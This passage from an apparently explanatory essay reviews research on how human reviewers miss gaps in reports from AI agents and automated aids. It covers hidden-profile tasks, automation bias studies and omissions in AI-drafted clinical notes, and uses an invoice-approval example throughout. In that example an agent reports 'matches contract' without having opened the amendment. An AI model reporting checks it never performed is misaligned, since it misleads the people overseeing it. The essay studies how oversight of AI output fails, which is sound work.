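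The senders in the experiment disclosed good news and withheld bad news, and they were right on average about how receivers would react. But the receivers' guesses and stated beliefs both show that many were not sceptical enough when a sender disclosed nothing, unless they had received repeated feedback.

Feedback helped here, although it had done nothing for the people estimating averages. A plausible reason is that a receiver who learns the hidden number after each silence can see what silence tends to mean, while someone who learns only that the true average was 110 and not 130 still has to work out why. If so, telling the accounts manager at the end of the quarter that 3% of her approvals were wrong would do little good. It would be more useful to show her the amendments that existed when the agents had reported none, which she would rarely learn about without an audit.

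The game is a poor model of the agents in the invoice story. The second agent didn't mention the attachment because it never opened it, and most of its omissions are innocent. A manager who followed the unravelling argument and assumed the worst every time would hold hundreds of sound payments. The supplier is much closer to the sender in the game. It signed the amendment, gains €4,000 if nobody mentions the new terms, and sent an invoice at the old price. That could be a clerical error, but an invoice that omits the current terms deserves more suspicion than an agent's report that omits them, because the supplier knows the terms and profits from leaving them out.

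### Half the facts can feel like enough

People might still avoid mistakes if they noticed that a file was incomplete, because they could ask for more information. *The illusion of information adequacy* (Gehlbach, Robinson and Fletcher, 2024) tested whether people notice, using 1,261 American adults recruited online. All of them read about a school whose water supply was drying up and recommended either merging it with another school or keeping the two separate.

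A control group of 252 people read three arguments for merging, three for staying separate and one neutral fact. Another 503 people read the neutral fact and only the arguments for merging, and 506 read it and only the arguments for staying separate. Half of the people with one-sided articles then rated how adequate their information was by answering questions about whether it was sufficient in quantity, relevant, important and trustworthy.

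Their ratings were almost identical to the control group's, with an estimated difference of 0.00 on a scale from 0 to 1 (95% confidence interval of about ±0.02). People with half the arguments also felt as competent to decide. Yet which half they read strongly affected their advice. In the control group, 55% recommended a merger. That share was 33 percentage points higher among those who had read only the case for merging, and 32 points lower among those who had read only the case against.

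People with half the facts were also more confident (0.71) than the control group (0.65), probably because a one-sided file contains no conflicting evidence and so makes a decision feel easier. A firm that uses reviewers' confidence to choose which approvals to recheck could therefore choose the wrong ones.

When asked to what extent they still had questions about important details, participants answered around the middle of the scale, and their answers were about the same whether they had read half the arguments or all of them. So if the firm added the question "Do you have enough information?" to the approval form, it would learn almost nothing about whether the file was complete.

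Gehlbach and colleagues gave the remaining participants who had read one-sided articles a second article containing the missing arguments. The researchers expected these people to stick to their first view more than they did. About two thirds in each group kept their original recommendation, but the two groups combined then recommended a merger about as often as the control group. Their confidence also fell from 0.71 to 0.67. This suggests that supplying a missing fact late is still worthwhile in review. However, these people had no stake in an invented school and had probably never thought about it before. An accounts manager who has already told a supplier that the money is on its way may be harder to persuade.

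One objection is that the main result is obvious, because participants who had no way of knowing that others had read more would naturally feel adequately informed. Gehlbach and colleagues raise this themselves and reply that real situations are often like that. This is a fair reply, but it changes what the experiment measures. In the number task, people failed to use something they knew about the missing part. Here they had little to use, except the suspicious fact that every argument supported the same conclusion. In terms of the five steps of review, many of these participants faced a gap they could hardly have detected. The researchers suggest that people could pause and list their open questions before judging, but they did not test this.

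### When several partial reports have to be combined

Firms often divide the facts about a decision among several people or agents, hoping that one will supply what another misses. Psychologists study this situation with a task called a hidden profile. The researcher distributes facts among group members so that the best option looks inferior to each of them, and only the combined facts show that it is best.

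In the following invented example, a buyer, an engineer and an accountant must choose between two suppliers, and every advantage counts equally.

| | Buyer | Engineer | Accountant | All facts combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known advantages of North | Lower price, faster delivery | Lower price, faster delivery | Lower price, faster delivery | 2 |
| Known advantages of South | Longer warranty | Fewer defects | Local repairs | 3 |
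| Better choice on these facts | North | North | North | South |

Before the meeting, all three people prefer North by two advantages to one. They could discover their mistake by sharing what they know, but they probably won't. Suppose each person has a 40% chance of mentioning any given fact. The chance that at least one of them mentions North's lower price is then 1 − 0.6³, or 78%. Only the buyer can mention the longer warranty, so it has a 40% chance of coming up. All three of South's advantages come up in only 0.4³, or about 6%, of meetings. And since everyone agrees from the start, they have little reason to prolong the discussion.

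Stasser and Titus introduced the task in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (1985). They asked groups of four students to choose among three candidates for student president. When every member had all the facts, about five groups in six picked the strongest candidate. When the facts formed a hidden profile, fewer than one group in four did.

Lu, Yuan and McLeod (2012) confirmed the pattern in *Twenty-Five Years of Hidden Profiles in Group Decision Making*, which combined 65 studies. Groups with a hidden profile were about eight times less likely to find the best answer than groups with full information. Groups decided better when they brought up more facts that only one member knew, but they talked far more about facts that everyone knew.

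It helps if people know who knows what. In an experiment by Stewart and Stasser (1995), groups discussed more of the unshared facts when the researchers told them which member was the expert on which candidate. In the example, the engineer would then know that she is the only source on defects, and the others would know to ask her.

#### Groups of language models

Language models that confer with each other show a similar weakness. Li, Naito and Shirado (2025) built HiddenBench, a set of 65 hidden-profile tasks, and ran it on models from several developers. When the facts were divided among a group of models, the group found the right answer about 30% of the time, compared with about 80% for a single model that had all the facts. Since the models could solve most of the tasks, the groups did worse mainly because of how they exchanged information. They tended to settle on the evidence they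 all had without asking what the others might know.

The test used models from 2025, so the percentages are probably out of date. It still shows a risk in workflows where several agents confer and send a person one joint recommendation. If the purchasing, engineering and finance agents agree on North, the manager sees a unanimous recommendation that may not mention South's advantages.

#### One reviewer with three reports

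A manager who receives three separate reports has an easier task than a member of a discussion group, because she doesn't have to draw facts out of colleagues or contradict them in a meeting. If each report contains everything its author knows, she has all five facts and can count three advantages against two. Lu, Yuan and McLeod found the eightfold difference in groups that had to exchange information, so it should not be applied to her.

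The arithmetic behind it does partly apply, because reports are short. If each report includes any given fact half the time, a fact known to all three authors has three chances to reach the manager and does so with a probability of 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5%. A fact known to only one author reaches her 50% of the time. Each of South's three advantages is known to only one author, so she sees all three in 12.5% of cases. This loss can occur without any conversation between the authors.

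Complete reports bring a different problem, which is uneven repetition. They mention each of North's two advantages three times and each of South's three advantages once, so North leads by six mentions to three. If every report ends with a recommendation, North also leads by three votes to none. A manager who goes by mentions or votes counts the same fact several times, an error called correlation neglect. She can avoid this by taking a few minutes to list each distinct fact once, with its source, which also shows her which facts depend on a single agent. The group experiments measured discussion, so they cannot show how often reviewers make this error.

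### Participants had nothing to look up

None of the people in these experiments could open a source record, but the accounts manager can search the mailbox. A critic might therefore say that the studies exaggerate the problem by not letting people check the source, as a sensible reviewer would.

This objection is strongest against the school experiment, whose participants could not have found the other arguments however much they doubted the article. It is weaker against the fault trees. The mechanics had a kind of record in their own experience of cars that would not start, but they still made only about half of the necessary correction. The people estimating averages needed no record, because they knew the rule for which numbers were hidden.

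Access to the record also helps only a manager who already suspects a gap, or whose job requires her to search every time. The experiments mostly concern what people do before any search, and they suggest that many would not check the mailbox. At work, a manager could do better or worse than the participants. An experienced manager may ask about amendments out of habit because she missed one years ago. But the participants in the number task knew exactly how their information had been selected and earned money for accuracy on eight short tasks, whereas she has a queue of invoices and a label saying that another party has already done the check.

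## What does automation bias do to a reviewer?

The accounts manager's screen shows "matches contract" before she has looked at anything, which suggests that somebody has already checked the answer. The people who filled in fault trees or estimated averages had no such message from a machine. If she relies on that label instead of searching herself, as the idea of automation bias predicts, she might find fewer of the gaps than a colleague who works without agents. Researchers have tested this prediction on students, pilots and radiologists, mostly by giving them an aid that raises no alarm when something is wrong.

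### An operator with nothing to do

In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) argues that engineers automate industrial plants and aircraft because they consider the operators unreliable, then leave the same operators to watch the automation and take over when it fails.

Bainbridge cites vigilance studies showing that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. She adds that operators will not monitor a system well once it has worked acceptably for a long time. Making them keep a written log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Similarly, a record of a manager clicking "approve" 200 times in a morning does not show that the manager paid attention to each decision.

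Bainbridge's other argument holds even for an operator who never tires. If a firm installs a computer because it decides faster or better than people do, nobody can check its decisions in real time by redoing the work. The operator can only judge whether they look acceptable, which she calls an "impossible task". This applies only partly to the invoices, because the manager can read a contract as well as any agent and mainly lacks time. It applies more fully to someone who has to approve an agent's summary of 300 scientific papers.

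Bainbridge also warns that automatic control can "camouflage" a failure by compensating for it until the failure is beyond control. She recommends that automatic systems "should fail obviously". The second agent returned "Matches contract", which gave the manager no sign that something was missing. If it had returned an empty field, she would have seen the gap at once.

### Complacency and automation bias

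For years, researchers treated complacency and automation bias as separate problems. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed the studies of both and proposed a single explanation based on attention.

Complacency means monitoring an automated system less closely than the job requires. It occurs when a person has several tasks at once and manual work competes with the automated task for attention. The manager would be complacent if she stopped reading the agents' notes because suppliers kept phoning her. Automation bias concerns how she reaches the decision. Even with one invoice and all morning to check it, she could still take "matches contract" as the answer to a question that no agent examined. According to Parasuraman and Manzey, in both cases people trust the system more than it deserves and so give less attention to checking it.

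Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, link automation bias to incorrect advice and complacency to missing advice. The older definition of automation bias used by Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka, the psychologists behind many of the early experiments, also includes omission errors, in which people miss a problem because the automation didn't flag it. Anyone comparing rates of automation bias across papers therefore has to check whether they include omission errors.

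*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) reports that the bias tends to increase when an aid recommends a specific action instead of only supporting the analysis, and when users aren't shown the aid's confidence in each case. The manager's screen has both faults. The paper also cites evidence that the bias appears even when people have only one task, such as reading scans for cancer, so protecting the manager from phone calls would not be enough to remove it.

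### What people miss when the aid is silent

To show that an aid causes people to miss things, a researcher has to compare people with and without it on the same events. *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, describes such a comparison, which she and her colleagues published in 1999.

Eighty students worked with a simplified flight display. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, and pressed buttons when the aircraft passed certain points on a map or when a gauge entered its red zone. Half also had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to do. These students knew the aid could miss events or give faulty instructions, and that the map and gauges were always right. Of 100 events, the aid handled 88 correctly, gave no prompt for six and gave a wrong instruction for six.

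| Average number of correct responses | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| 88 events with a correct prompt | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 6 events with no prompt | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| 6 events with a wrong instruction | 2.1 | 6.0 |
| All 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

(The figure of 6.0 comes from subtracting the other results from the total. The group without the aid received no prompts at all, so the rows only sort the same events for comparison.)

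Students with the aid missed 41% of the events it did not announce, compared with 3% for students without it. The test was lenient because Skitka counted any response to these six events, even pressing the wrong button, as noticing them.

The aid announced 94% of events, but on average the students believed it announced only 81%. Underestimating the aid was therefore not enough to make them watch the gauges. Students who agreed that the aid let them off-load responsibility missed more of the unannounced events (a correlation of 0.44). But they gave this answer after the task, so some may have been explaining their own performance.

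#### Pilots and radiologists

Professionals do this too. In a 1992 simulator study by Mosier and colleagues, which Jovchevski and colleagues describe, an automated checklist wrongly advised pilots to shut down the engine that was not on fire. Three quarters of them followed the advice, a commission error, while only one quarter of the pilots using a traditional checklist shut down that engine. A later study, *Automation Bias* (1998) by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, also examined omission errors in automated cockpits and found that experienced pilots were more prone to them than inexperienced ones.

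Radiologists can use software that marks suspicious areas on a mammogram. *Effects of Incorrect Computer-Aided Detection (CAD) Output on Human Decision-Making in Mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2004) reported that readers who had such software found fewer of the cancers it had failed to mark than readers who worked without it. In 2013 the same group reported that the software helped less skilled readers with fairly easy cancers, but that the most skilled readers did worse with it on difficult ones.

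These studies give little support for the idea that experience protects people from automation bias, so firms have little reason to expect that giving review to senior staff would prevent it. Jovchevski and colleagues do mention one study in which less experienced radiologists were more likely to follow wrong AI advice about mammograms, but the advice reduced accuracy at every level of experience.

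#### Prescribing errors without an alert

The experiment in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017) is the most informative for the invoice case because its task resembles approving items from a list. In the experiment, 120 Australian medical students in their last two years prescribed medicines for nine invented patients on a simulated hospital system. Each case contained one real error, a medicine the patient should not have received. A pharmacist rated one of the nine errors as potentially lethal and five as serious.

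Each student worked through three cases with no computer support, three with correct alerts and three with incorrect support. In the cases with incorrect support, the system gave no alert for the real error and raised a false alarm about a safe medicine. The students had read that the alerts were highly accurate but occasionally wrong, and that they should always check them against the built-in drug reference. Students counted as detecting an error if they removed the medicine or corrected the order, for example by lowering a harmful dose.

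| | No support | Correct alerts | Incorrect support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real errors missed | 49.1% | 8.3% | 77.8% |
| Safe medicines wrongly left out | 7.4% | 5.3% | 64.3% |

The students caught 51% of the real errors with no support, but only 22% when they had support and the alert was missing, a drop of 28.7 percentage points.

Lyell and colleagues also report that correct alerts cut the total number of errors by 58.8%, from 320 without support to 132, and that incorrect support raised it by 86.6%, to 597. These totals include transcription mistakes and wrongly omitted medicines, so the percentages do not measure changes in the catch rate.

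The missing alert and the false alarm always came in the same case, which limits what the 28.7 points can show. Some students may have dealt with the false alarm and then felt that they had found the problem. If so, an aid that gave no alerts at all might do less harm. But agents in real workflows usually report something. The manager sees a matching quantity, a matching price and a recommendation, and any of these might also make her feel that the checking is done.

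The students also had little experience and treated no real patients. Lyell and colleagues say the size of the effect in hospitals will depend on the users, the tasks and the accuracy of the system. Interruptions and more complex cases made no detectable difference to automation bias. But the "complex" cases were only slightly harder than the simple ones even without support (students missed 48% of errors, against 46%), so the experiment was a weak test of complexity.

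### Looking at the evidence without using it

The students could open the drug reference with a click, and people in the flight task had accurate gauges on the same screen. People can still miss a fault then, either because they never look at the evidence or because they look and go along with the aid anyway. Jovchevski and colleagues call the first weak automation bias and the second strong automation bias. Lyell and colleagues cite experiments that found the second kind, in which people viewed all the information they needed to tell that the aid was wrong and still made the error. Researchers call this "looking but not seeing".

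Jovchevski and colleagues give a military example. During the Iraq War in 2003, US Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three aircrew. Investigations found that the operators had followed the system's threat classification even though they had noticed that some of its displays were incorrect.

One account of why people do this is that they use the aid as a shortcut to save mental effort. Another is that they believe the machine judges better than they do. Skitka, who favours the first, found only a weak correlation in one experiment between believing that computers are superior and making commission errors. Such beliefs had strongly predicted compliance in her earlier work, but those participants could easily reach all the relevant data. Her explanation is that beliefs matter most when checking is easy, and that effort matters more when people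 have to look for the information. An amendment in an email attachment takes some effort to find, so if she is right, putting the attachment one click away will help more than telling the manager that agents make mistakes.

A reviewer can also miss a gap without any bias. Jovchevski and colleagues hold that automation bias requires accessible evidence against the aid. A manager who misses a price cut agreed only by telephone has made an error, but she had no evidence to overlook. They also exclude errors caused by an unreasonable workload. On that view, if a manager has two minutes for each invoice and needs 20 minutes to search a mailbox, the problem is staffing. Training in vigilance will not help in either case.

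### Why reliable systems make rare faults harder to find

Every case in the prescribing experiment contained an error, and the students still missed most of the errors that had no alert. Real reviewers see many correct items for each faulty one, and the rarity of errors itself makes people miss a larger share of them.

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) measured how often people miss rare targets in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*. People looked for tools in cluttered images that imitated airport baggage screening. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in a hundred did. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect. People who seldom find anything tend to stop searching sooner and to answer "nothing there" more readily.

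Searching a picture is different from reading an invoice, so the percentages do not carry over, but the direction of the effect probably does. When agents report nine amendments in ten instead of half, only 1.1% of the invoices with no reported amendment contain one, down from 5.3%, and the manager may go for days without finding anything. Lyell and colleagues draw the same conclusion from earlier monitoring experiments, which found that people over-rely more on highly accurate automation. They write that when such a system fails, the clinician will be even less able to detect it.

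A firm can still be better off with agents that leave fewer gaps, even if its reviewers notice a smaller share of them. In the earlier example of 1,000 payments, the manager overlooked 25 of the 50 gaps. If the agents reported 90% of amendments, only ten gaps would remain. Even if she noticed just a fifth of those because they were so rare, she would overlook eight.

Her review becomes less valuable. At the earlier rates for retrieving the fact and acting on it, she would stop between one and two wrong payments in 1,000. With the earlier costs for reading time and false alarms, each payment she stopped would cost the firm about €5,500, more than the €4,000 cost of an overpayment. A firm that had measured her catch rate only before it improved the agents would not know that her review now cost more than it saved.

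Reviewers can also lose skill. Bainbridge pointed out that operators lose abilities they do not use, so someone who has only watched a process for years is inexperienced when they have to take over. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* (van Zyl, 2026) cites a study of doctors who had used AI to find growths during colonoscopies. When they worked without it, the share of examinations in which they found a growth had fallen from 28% to 22%. The patients may also have changed over that time, which could make the comparison misleading. Still, a drop of about a fifth is large enough to question whether reviewers will stay as good as they were before AI agents arrived.

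### Are two people better than one?

A firm may respond by adding a second person. If each person misses 31% of unannounced events, and their misses are independent, both will miss the same event less than 10% of the time.

Skitka tested this with 144 students, 48 working alone and 96 in pairs, on the same flight display. The aid again failed to announce six events and gave six wrong instructions. In each pair, the "pilot" used the joystick and buttons, and the "co-pilot" helped monitor the display. On average, participants missed 1.85 of the six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions. Having a partner made no significant difference to either number.

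If two people missed events independently, together they would have missed about 0.6 of the six events. With 48 crews of each size, an improvement that large would almost certainly have shown up, though an improvement of half an event might not have. The second person may therefore still have helped a little, but a crew's miss rate can't be calculated by multiplying its members' miss rates, at least when they share a screen and an aid.

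One possible reason, discussed in Skitka's report, is social loafing, the tendency to make less effort as a member of a group. In a 1989 experiment she cites, people in groups of three made more than twice as many errors in detecting brief flashes on a screen as people working alone. Another possible reason is that the co-pilots were busy, since Skitka gave each of them 75 multiplication problems to represent a real co-pilot's other duties. A co-pilot without those problems might have noticed more, but few firms have second reviewers with no other work. Skitka also mentions a parallel study of professional pilots, in which two-person crews still showed automation bias, but the study had no pilots working alone for comparison.

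The second approver of an invoice is in a somewhat different position from a co-pilot because she usually sees the item later, with the first approval already on it. That gives her another reason to assume the invoice has been checked, but also a chance to check something else. Flight simulator studies can't settle which effect matters more. A firm could find out by hiding the first decision from her on a random sample of invoices.

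### Doctors and advice from language models

Most of these experiments used alerts, marks or short instructions. A language model gives advice in fluent prose with reasons, which might make its errors easier to spot or more persuasive.

The first results suggest that doctors remain vulnerable. Van Zyl cites a randomised trial in which physicians used a state-of-the-art language model for diagnosis and showed significant automation bias when its answers were wrong. Van Zyl gives the direction of the effect but not its size, so the result cannot be compared with the 28.7 points from the prescribing experiment.

 

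The trial also tested wrong advice, not incomplete advice. Missing information often leads to a wrong recommendation, as the missing amendment did. But a physician can check a diagnosis against the symptoms in the case description, while the manager has nothing on her screen that conflicts with the recommendation. Separate experiments have tested how well people spot content missing from an AI draft.

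Recent reviews agree with the older work on the main points. Van Zyl reports that reviews from 2025 found that automation bias is more common under time pressure and also affects highly experienced practitioners. Jovchevski and colleagues list Romeo and Conti's 2025 systematic review of 35 studies among the works that treat excessive trust as a primary cause. These reviews are limited by the studies available, many of which are short simulations in which mistakes harm nobody.

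### Is it a mistake to rely on an aid that is usually right?

One could object that the word "bias" is unfair, because checking takes time and a person who relies on a mostly correct aid may do better overall than one who checks everything. The students in the flight task did better with the aid, with 88.7 correct responses against 83.7 without it.

The prescribing results allow a rough estimate of how good an aid has to be. Students caught 91.7% of the errors that had an alert, 22.2% of those whose alert was missing, and 50.9% with no support. If x is the share of errors for which the system gives an alert, it does as well as no support when

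0.917x + 0.222(1 − x) = 0.509

which gives an x of about 0.41. A system that flags more than 41% of errors would therefore help on balance, if people behaved the same way at every level of reliability. (They probably rely less on a system that often fails, so the true threshold may be different.) With a system that flags 90%, doctors would catch about 85% of all errors. A hospital that switched it off to cure automation bias would harm its patients.

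So the objection succeeds against the claim that aids make people worse in general, but it doesn't help a firm that relies on the reviewer to catch what the aid missed. The system misses 10% of errors, and doctors using it miss 78% of those, so 7.8% of all errors get past both. A firm would expect only 4.9% if it assumed that these doctors miss errors at the same 49% rate as doctors without the system. Another 7.5% of errors get through because people override correct alerts.

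The average also doesn't reflect how much harm each error does. In the flight task, students with the aid gave 11.2 more correct responses on events it announced properly, 3.9 fewer when its instructions were wrong, and 2.3 fewer on events it did not announce. If missing an unannounced event did more than about three times as much damage as any other error, the students would have been better off without the aid. In the earlier accounts department example, a wrongly held payment cost €300 and a missed amendment cost €4,000.

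It is also doubtful that the students made a sensible trade. If they had stopped watching the gauges to concentrate on the joystick, they should have tracked the target better than the group without the aid, but they did not do significantly better. Nor did they find the task easier. They may have had little at stake, since they took part for course credit. The manager has more at stake, and the €4 mailbox search is still worthwhile for her even when the agents report nine amendments in ten.

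### People who ignore good advice

Other research finds the opposite of over-reliance, which Dietvorst and colleagues (2015) named algorithm aversion. As Jovchevski and colleagues describe it, people discount or avoid an algorithm's advice after seeing it make mistakes, even when the algorithm demonstrably outperforms human judgement.

In the prescribing experiment, students also overrode a correct alert and prescribed the dangerous medicine in 8.3% of cases, often explaining that the patient usually took it or that it treated the patient's condition. They disregarded about a third of the false alarms, often after consulting the drug reference. Lyell and colleagues conclude that people had trouble recognising both when the system was wrong and when it was right.

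Some people trust aids too little, which counts against any general statement that people trust machines too much. But this does not explain why students in the flight and prescribing experiments, and radiologists reading mammograms, found fewer of the faults the aid did not flag when they had an aid than when they had none. The findings on pairs are weaker because they rest mainly on one experiment with busy co-pilots. The evidence on language models is newer and concerns wrong advice more than missing facts.

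Algorithm aversion may not lead a manager to check more of the invoices her agents don't flag. It develops when people see an algorithm fail, and suppliers complain about wrongly held invoices but not about overpayments. Over a year she could learn to doubt the agents' warnings, many of which are right, while continuing to approve the invoices on which they reported nothing.

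## How often do reviewers catch what an AI draft leaves out?

Like the accounts manager, many doctors now approve text that an AI system has written. An AI scribe records and transcribes a consultation, then uses a large language model to draft the clinical note, which the doctor reviews and signs. Researchers have counted what such drafts leave out and measured how much doctors notice when checking similar texts.

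### What the drafts leave out

Omissions are the most common error in AI-written consultation notes. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) report in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* that omissions made up 54% to 86.3% of all errors across three audits. For one audit, Kernberg, Gold and Mohan (2024) had ChatGPT-4 write structured notes from recordings of medical visits. Anderson and colleagues (2025) evaluated scribe products on simulated visits, and Biro and colleagues (2025) conducted the third audit.

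Some of the spread probably comes from differences in what auditors count as an omission. A good note should leave out much of what people say in a consultation, so an auditor has to decide which missing facts matter. An auditor who expects the note to contain nearly everything will count many more omissions.

A share of errors also doesn't show how often omissions happen or how much harm they do. *For the record* (O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2026), a narrative review of 57 studies, cites reported rates of 1.47% of note sentences for invented content and 3.45% of transcript sentences for omissions. Assessors classed 44% of the invented sentences as serious enough to change a patient's diagnosis or treatment, compared with 16.7% of the omissions. Serious inventions therefore affect about 0.65% of note sentences, and serious omissions about 0.58% of transcript sentences. Since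 people say more than a note records, serious omissions probably still outnumber serious inventions. For example, a visit with 100 spoken sentences and a 30-sentence note would have an average of 0.6 serious omissions and 0.2 serious inventions.

Doctors also leave facts out of their notes. Fox and colleagues compared 98 clinician-written notes from two public collections with transcripts of the same consultations, and found at least one material discrepancy in every note. In one collection, missing facts made up 56% of the discrepancies, within the range for AI-written notes. O'Kane and colleagues cite a direct comparison in which AI omitted less than clinicians but added more unnecessary or invented detail. A hospital that wants to know whether AI scribes have made its records worse should therefore compare the scribes' notes with those its doctors wrote themselves.

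### Twenty doctors and four faulty drafts

In a separate study, *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care*, Biro and colleagues (2025) tested what doctors do with faulty drafts. Many clinics let patients send questions through a website called a patient portal, and some now use a language model to draft the replies. In a simulation, 20 primary care physicians from 13 clinical sites in the Baltimore–Washington area each received 18 patient messages with AI-generated replies to edit and "send".

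Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes the four replies that contained significant errors. One misspelled the name of a medicine, and another gave outdated advice about COVID-19 vaccination. In the other two, the draft failed to recognise an emergency. One patient had urgent signs of a possible blood clot, and the other was a child with textbook signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes.

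The reply about the child gave generic information about stomach viruses and did not mention ketoacidosis or the need for urgent care. Only five of the 20 physicians caught this omission.

At least 13 of the 20 physicians missed each of the four errors. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that they missed two thirds of the faulty drafts on average. An error counted as caught only if the physician corrected it before sending the reply. The catch rate was 25% for the ketoacidosis. These figures imply that about seven physicians (35%) caught each of the other three errors, which were the blood clot, the misspelling and the vaccination advice.

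Between 35% and 45% of the physicians sent each faulty draft unedited. Since at least 65% missed each error, at least a fifth of them must have edited the draft but left the error in place. A clinic that treated edits as proof of careful reading would wrongly count these replies as well reviewed.

In a survey after the simulation, 90% of the physicians said they trusted the AI's performance and 75% considered the drafts safe to use. Biro and colleagues suggest that the physicians may have become less vigilant because most drafts were sound. If so, the catch rate could be lower in a real clinic where fewer drafts are faulty than in the simulation, in which more than a fifth were.

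Every physician in the study by Biro and colleagues worked from AI drafts, so the results can't show how many would have missed the ketoacidosis when writing their own reply. The prescribing experiment by Lyell and colleagues included a comparison without the aid, which makes it better evidence that the aid causes misses. The study by Biro and colleagues still shows that physicians can miss a gap they are able to detect. The child's symptoms were in the message, and a primary care physician can be expected to know what they mean.

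### Radiologists who proofread reports

Reviewers do much better when their only task is to look for errors. Zhou, Wei and colleagues tested eight people on 200 reports from a hospital in Wenzhou, which radiologists had written in their normal work (*Error Detection and Correction in Chinese Radiology Reports Using Large Language Models*, 2026). Half of the reports contained a total of 120 errors, and the rest had none.

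The four radiologists in the test flagged 73% of the omissions on average, with individual results ranging from 56% to 88%. Both the best and the worst were junior radiologists, so seniority doesn't explain the range. Experience seemed to matter more in *Error Detection in Emergency Radiology Reports Using a Large Language Model* (2026), which tested twelve radiologists and counted errors of all kinds together. Residents (doctors still in training) caught 51.6% and 53.1% of the errors, compared with 68.8% to 93.8% for senior and attending radiologists.

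These tasks are easier than noticing that a fact is absent, because the text itself often contains a clue. Zhou and colleagues excluded reports whose errors could be confirmed only by looking at the scan again. *Large Language Model–Assisted Radiology Report Quality Assurance* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested three radiologists at a hospital in Kunming. It counts an omission when a finding appears in the description of the scan but not in the conclusion, or the reverse, so a careful reader can discover the omission by comparing the two. The test would not include a tumour that the original radiologist overlooked and mentioned in neither part.

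Missing words can also make a sentence nonsensical. *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software* (Zhou, Blackley and colleagues, 2018) gives examples from notes that doctors had dictated. In one, the software dropped "anticoagulation" and wrote that "long-term she should be discussed" with the patient's doctor. Any reader would see that something is wrong. In another, a patient was allergic to three medicines and yellow dye, but the software wrote "Allergies: Yellow dye". That line reads normally, so a reviewer could correct it only from memory, the recording or the patient's chart.

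The results from Wenzhou suggest that specialist knowledge helps reviewers catch omissions even when the text contains a clue. Two people without medical training caught 20% of the omissions and 44% of the semantic errors, such as misused words, while the radiologists averaged 73% and 79%. Someone without training may notice that a word looks odd but not know which finding a conclusion should include. But the comparison included only two untrained people, and they caught 31% and 6% of the omissions.

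### Catch rates and false alarms

A reviewer who flags every draft has a catch rate of 100%, so the catch rate alone doesn't show whether a reviewer can tell faulty drafts from sound ones. A firm also needs the false-alarm rate, the share of sound drafts that the reviewer flags.

In the Wenzhou test, the junior radiologists caught 80% of all errors with a false-alarm rate of 1%. Doctors who weren't radiologists caught 66% with a false-alarm rate of 13%. The difference in false alarms matters because most real reports are sound. In the Kunming hospital, 4.6% of 95,582 reports contained an error that could be found in the text.

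Suppose each group checks 1,000 reports, of which 46 have an error, and performs as it did in the test. The junior radiologists would flag 37 faulty reports and about 10 sound ones, so about four in five of their flags would be right. The other doctors would flag 30 faulty reports and 124 sound ones, so only about one flag in five would be right. Colleagues who had to follow up these flags might soon stop taking them seriously.

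More false alarms would also reduce the benefit of the accounts manager's review. In the earlier example, she wrongly held 2% of the sound payments, and her review left the firm €64,300 better off per 1,000 payments. If she wrongly held 13% but stopped the same 18 overpayments, the benefit would fall to about €33,000.

The Kunming test can't provide a false-alarm rate, because all 300 of its reports contained errors. But the radiologists got credit only for assigning an error to the right category, which guarded against indiscriminate flagging. The three radiologists correctly classified 67%, 53% and 45% of the errors. They may have noticed others but put them in the wrong category.

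The simulation with patient messages included 14 drafts without significant errors, so researchers could in principle calculate a false-alarm rate from it. They would have to separate edits that treat correct content as wrong from edits that only change the wording, because a physician who rewrites a sound reply to suit her own style has not raised a false alarm.

### What doctors correct before signing dictated notes

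The most encouraging figures come from dictation. O'Kane and colleagues write that human review cut clinically significant errors in notes made with speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. These percentages come from a 2018 study by Zhou and colleagues and are shares of notes with at least one such error. The study covered 217 notes that 144 doctors dictated in 2016, well before language models drafted clinical notes. Researchers compared each recording with the software's text, the text after a professional transcriptionist edited it, and the version the doctor signed.

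| | Software's text | After the transcriptionist | After the doctor signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notes with a clinically significant error | 138 (63.6%) | 32 (14.7%) | 17 (7.8%) |
| Clinically significant errors | 468 | 41 | 21 |
| Deletions (missing words) | 2,829 | 174 | 133 |
| Insertions (added words) | 2,200 | 99 | 81 |

Most of the improvement came from the transcriptionists, who reduced the number of clinically significant errors by 91%. The doctors then reduced the remaining errors by about half, from 41 to 21. These are net changes, so they would not show any new errors that either group introduced while editing.

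The transcriptionists had the recording, which was the source record here, and used it to reduce missing-word errors by 94% and added-word errors by 95%. An AI scribe replaces both the speech software and the transcriptionist, so a hospital that adopts one should not expect its doctors' review to achieve the fall from 63.6% to 7.8%. The doctors roughly halved the errors that reached them, which is a better guide to what to expect. Even that may be optimistic for someone like the accounts manager, because the doctors were checking their own words and could remember what they had meant to say.

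Doctors added information to 59 of the 217 notes (27%) before signing them. The study does not show how many of these additions restored something the patient needed and how many were afterthoughts, but they suggest that some doctors read the notes with the patient in mind.

Other doctors seem to have barely read the notes they signed. When transcriptionists could not make out a word, they left a blank with question marks around it for the doctor to fill in. Sixteen of the signed notes still contained these marked blanks, even though they are about the easiest kind of gap to notice, and in three of those notes the missing word was clinically significant. Half of the notes went unsigned for more than 23 hours, and one for 146 days, by which time the doctor may have forgotten the missing word.

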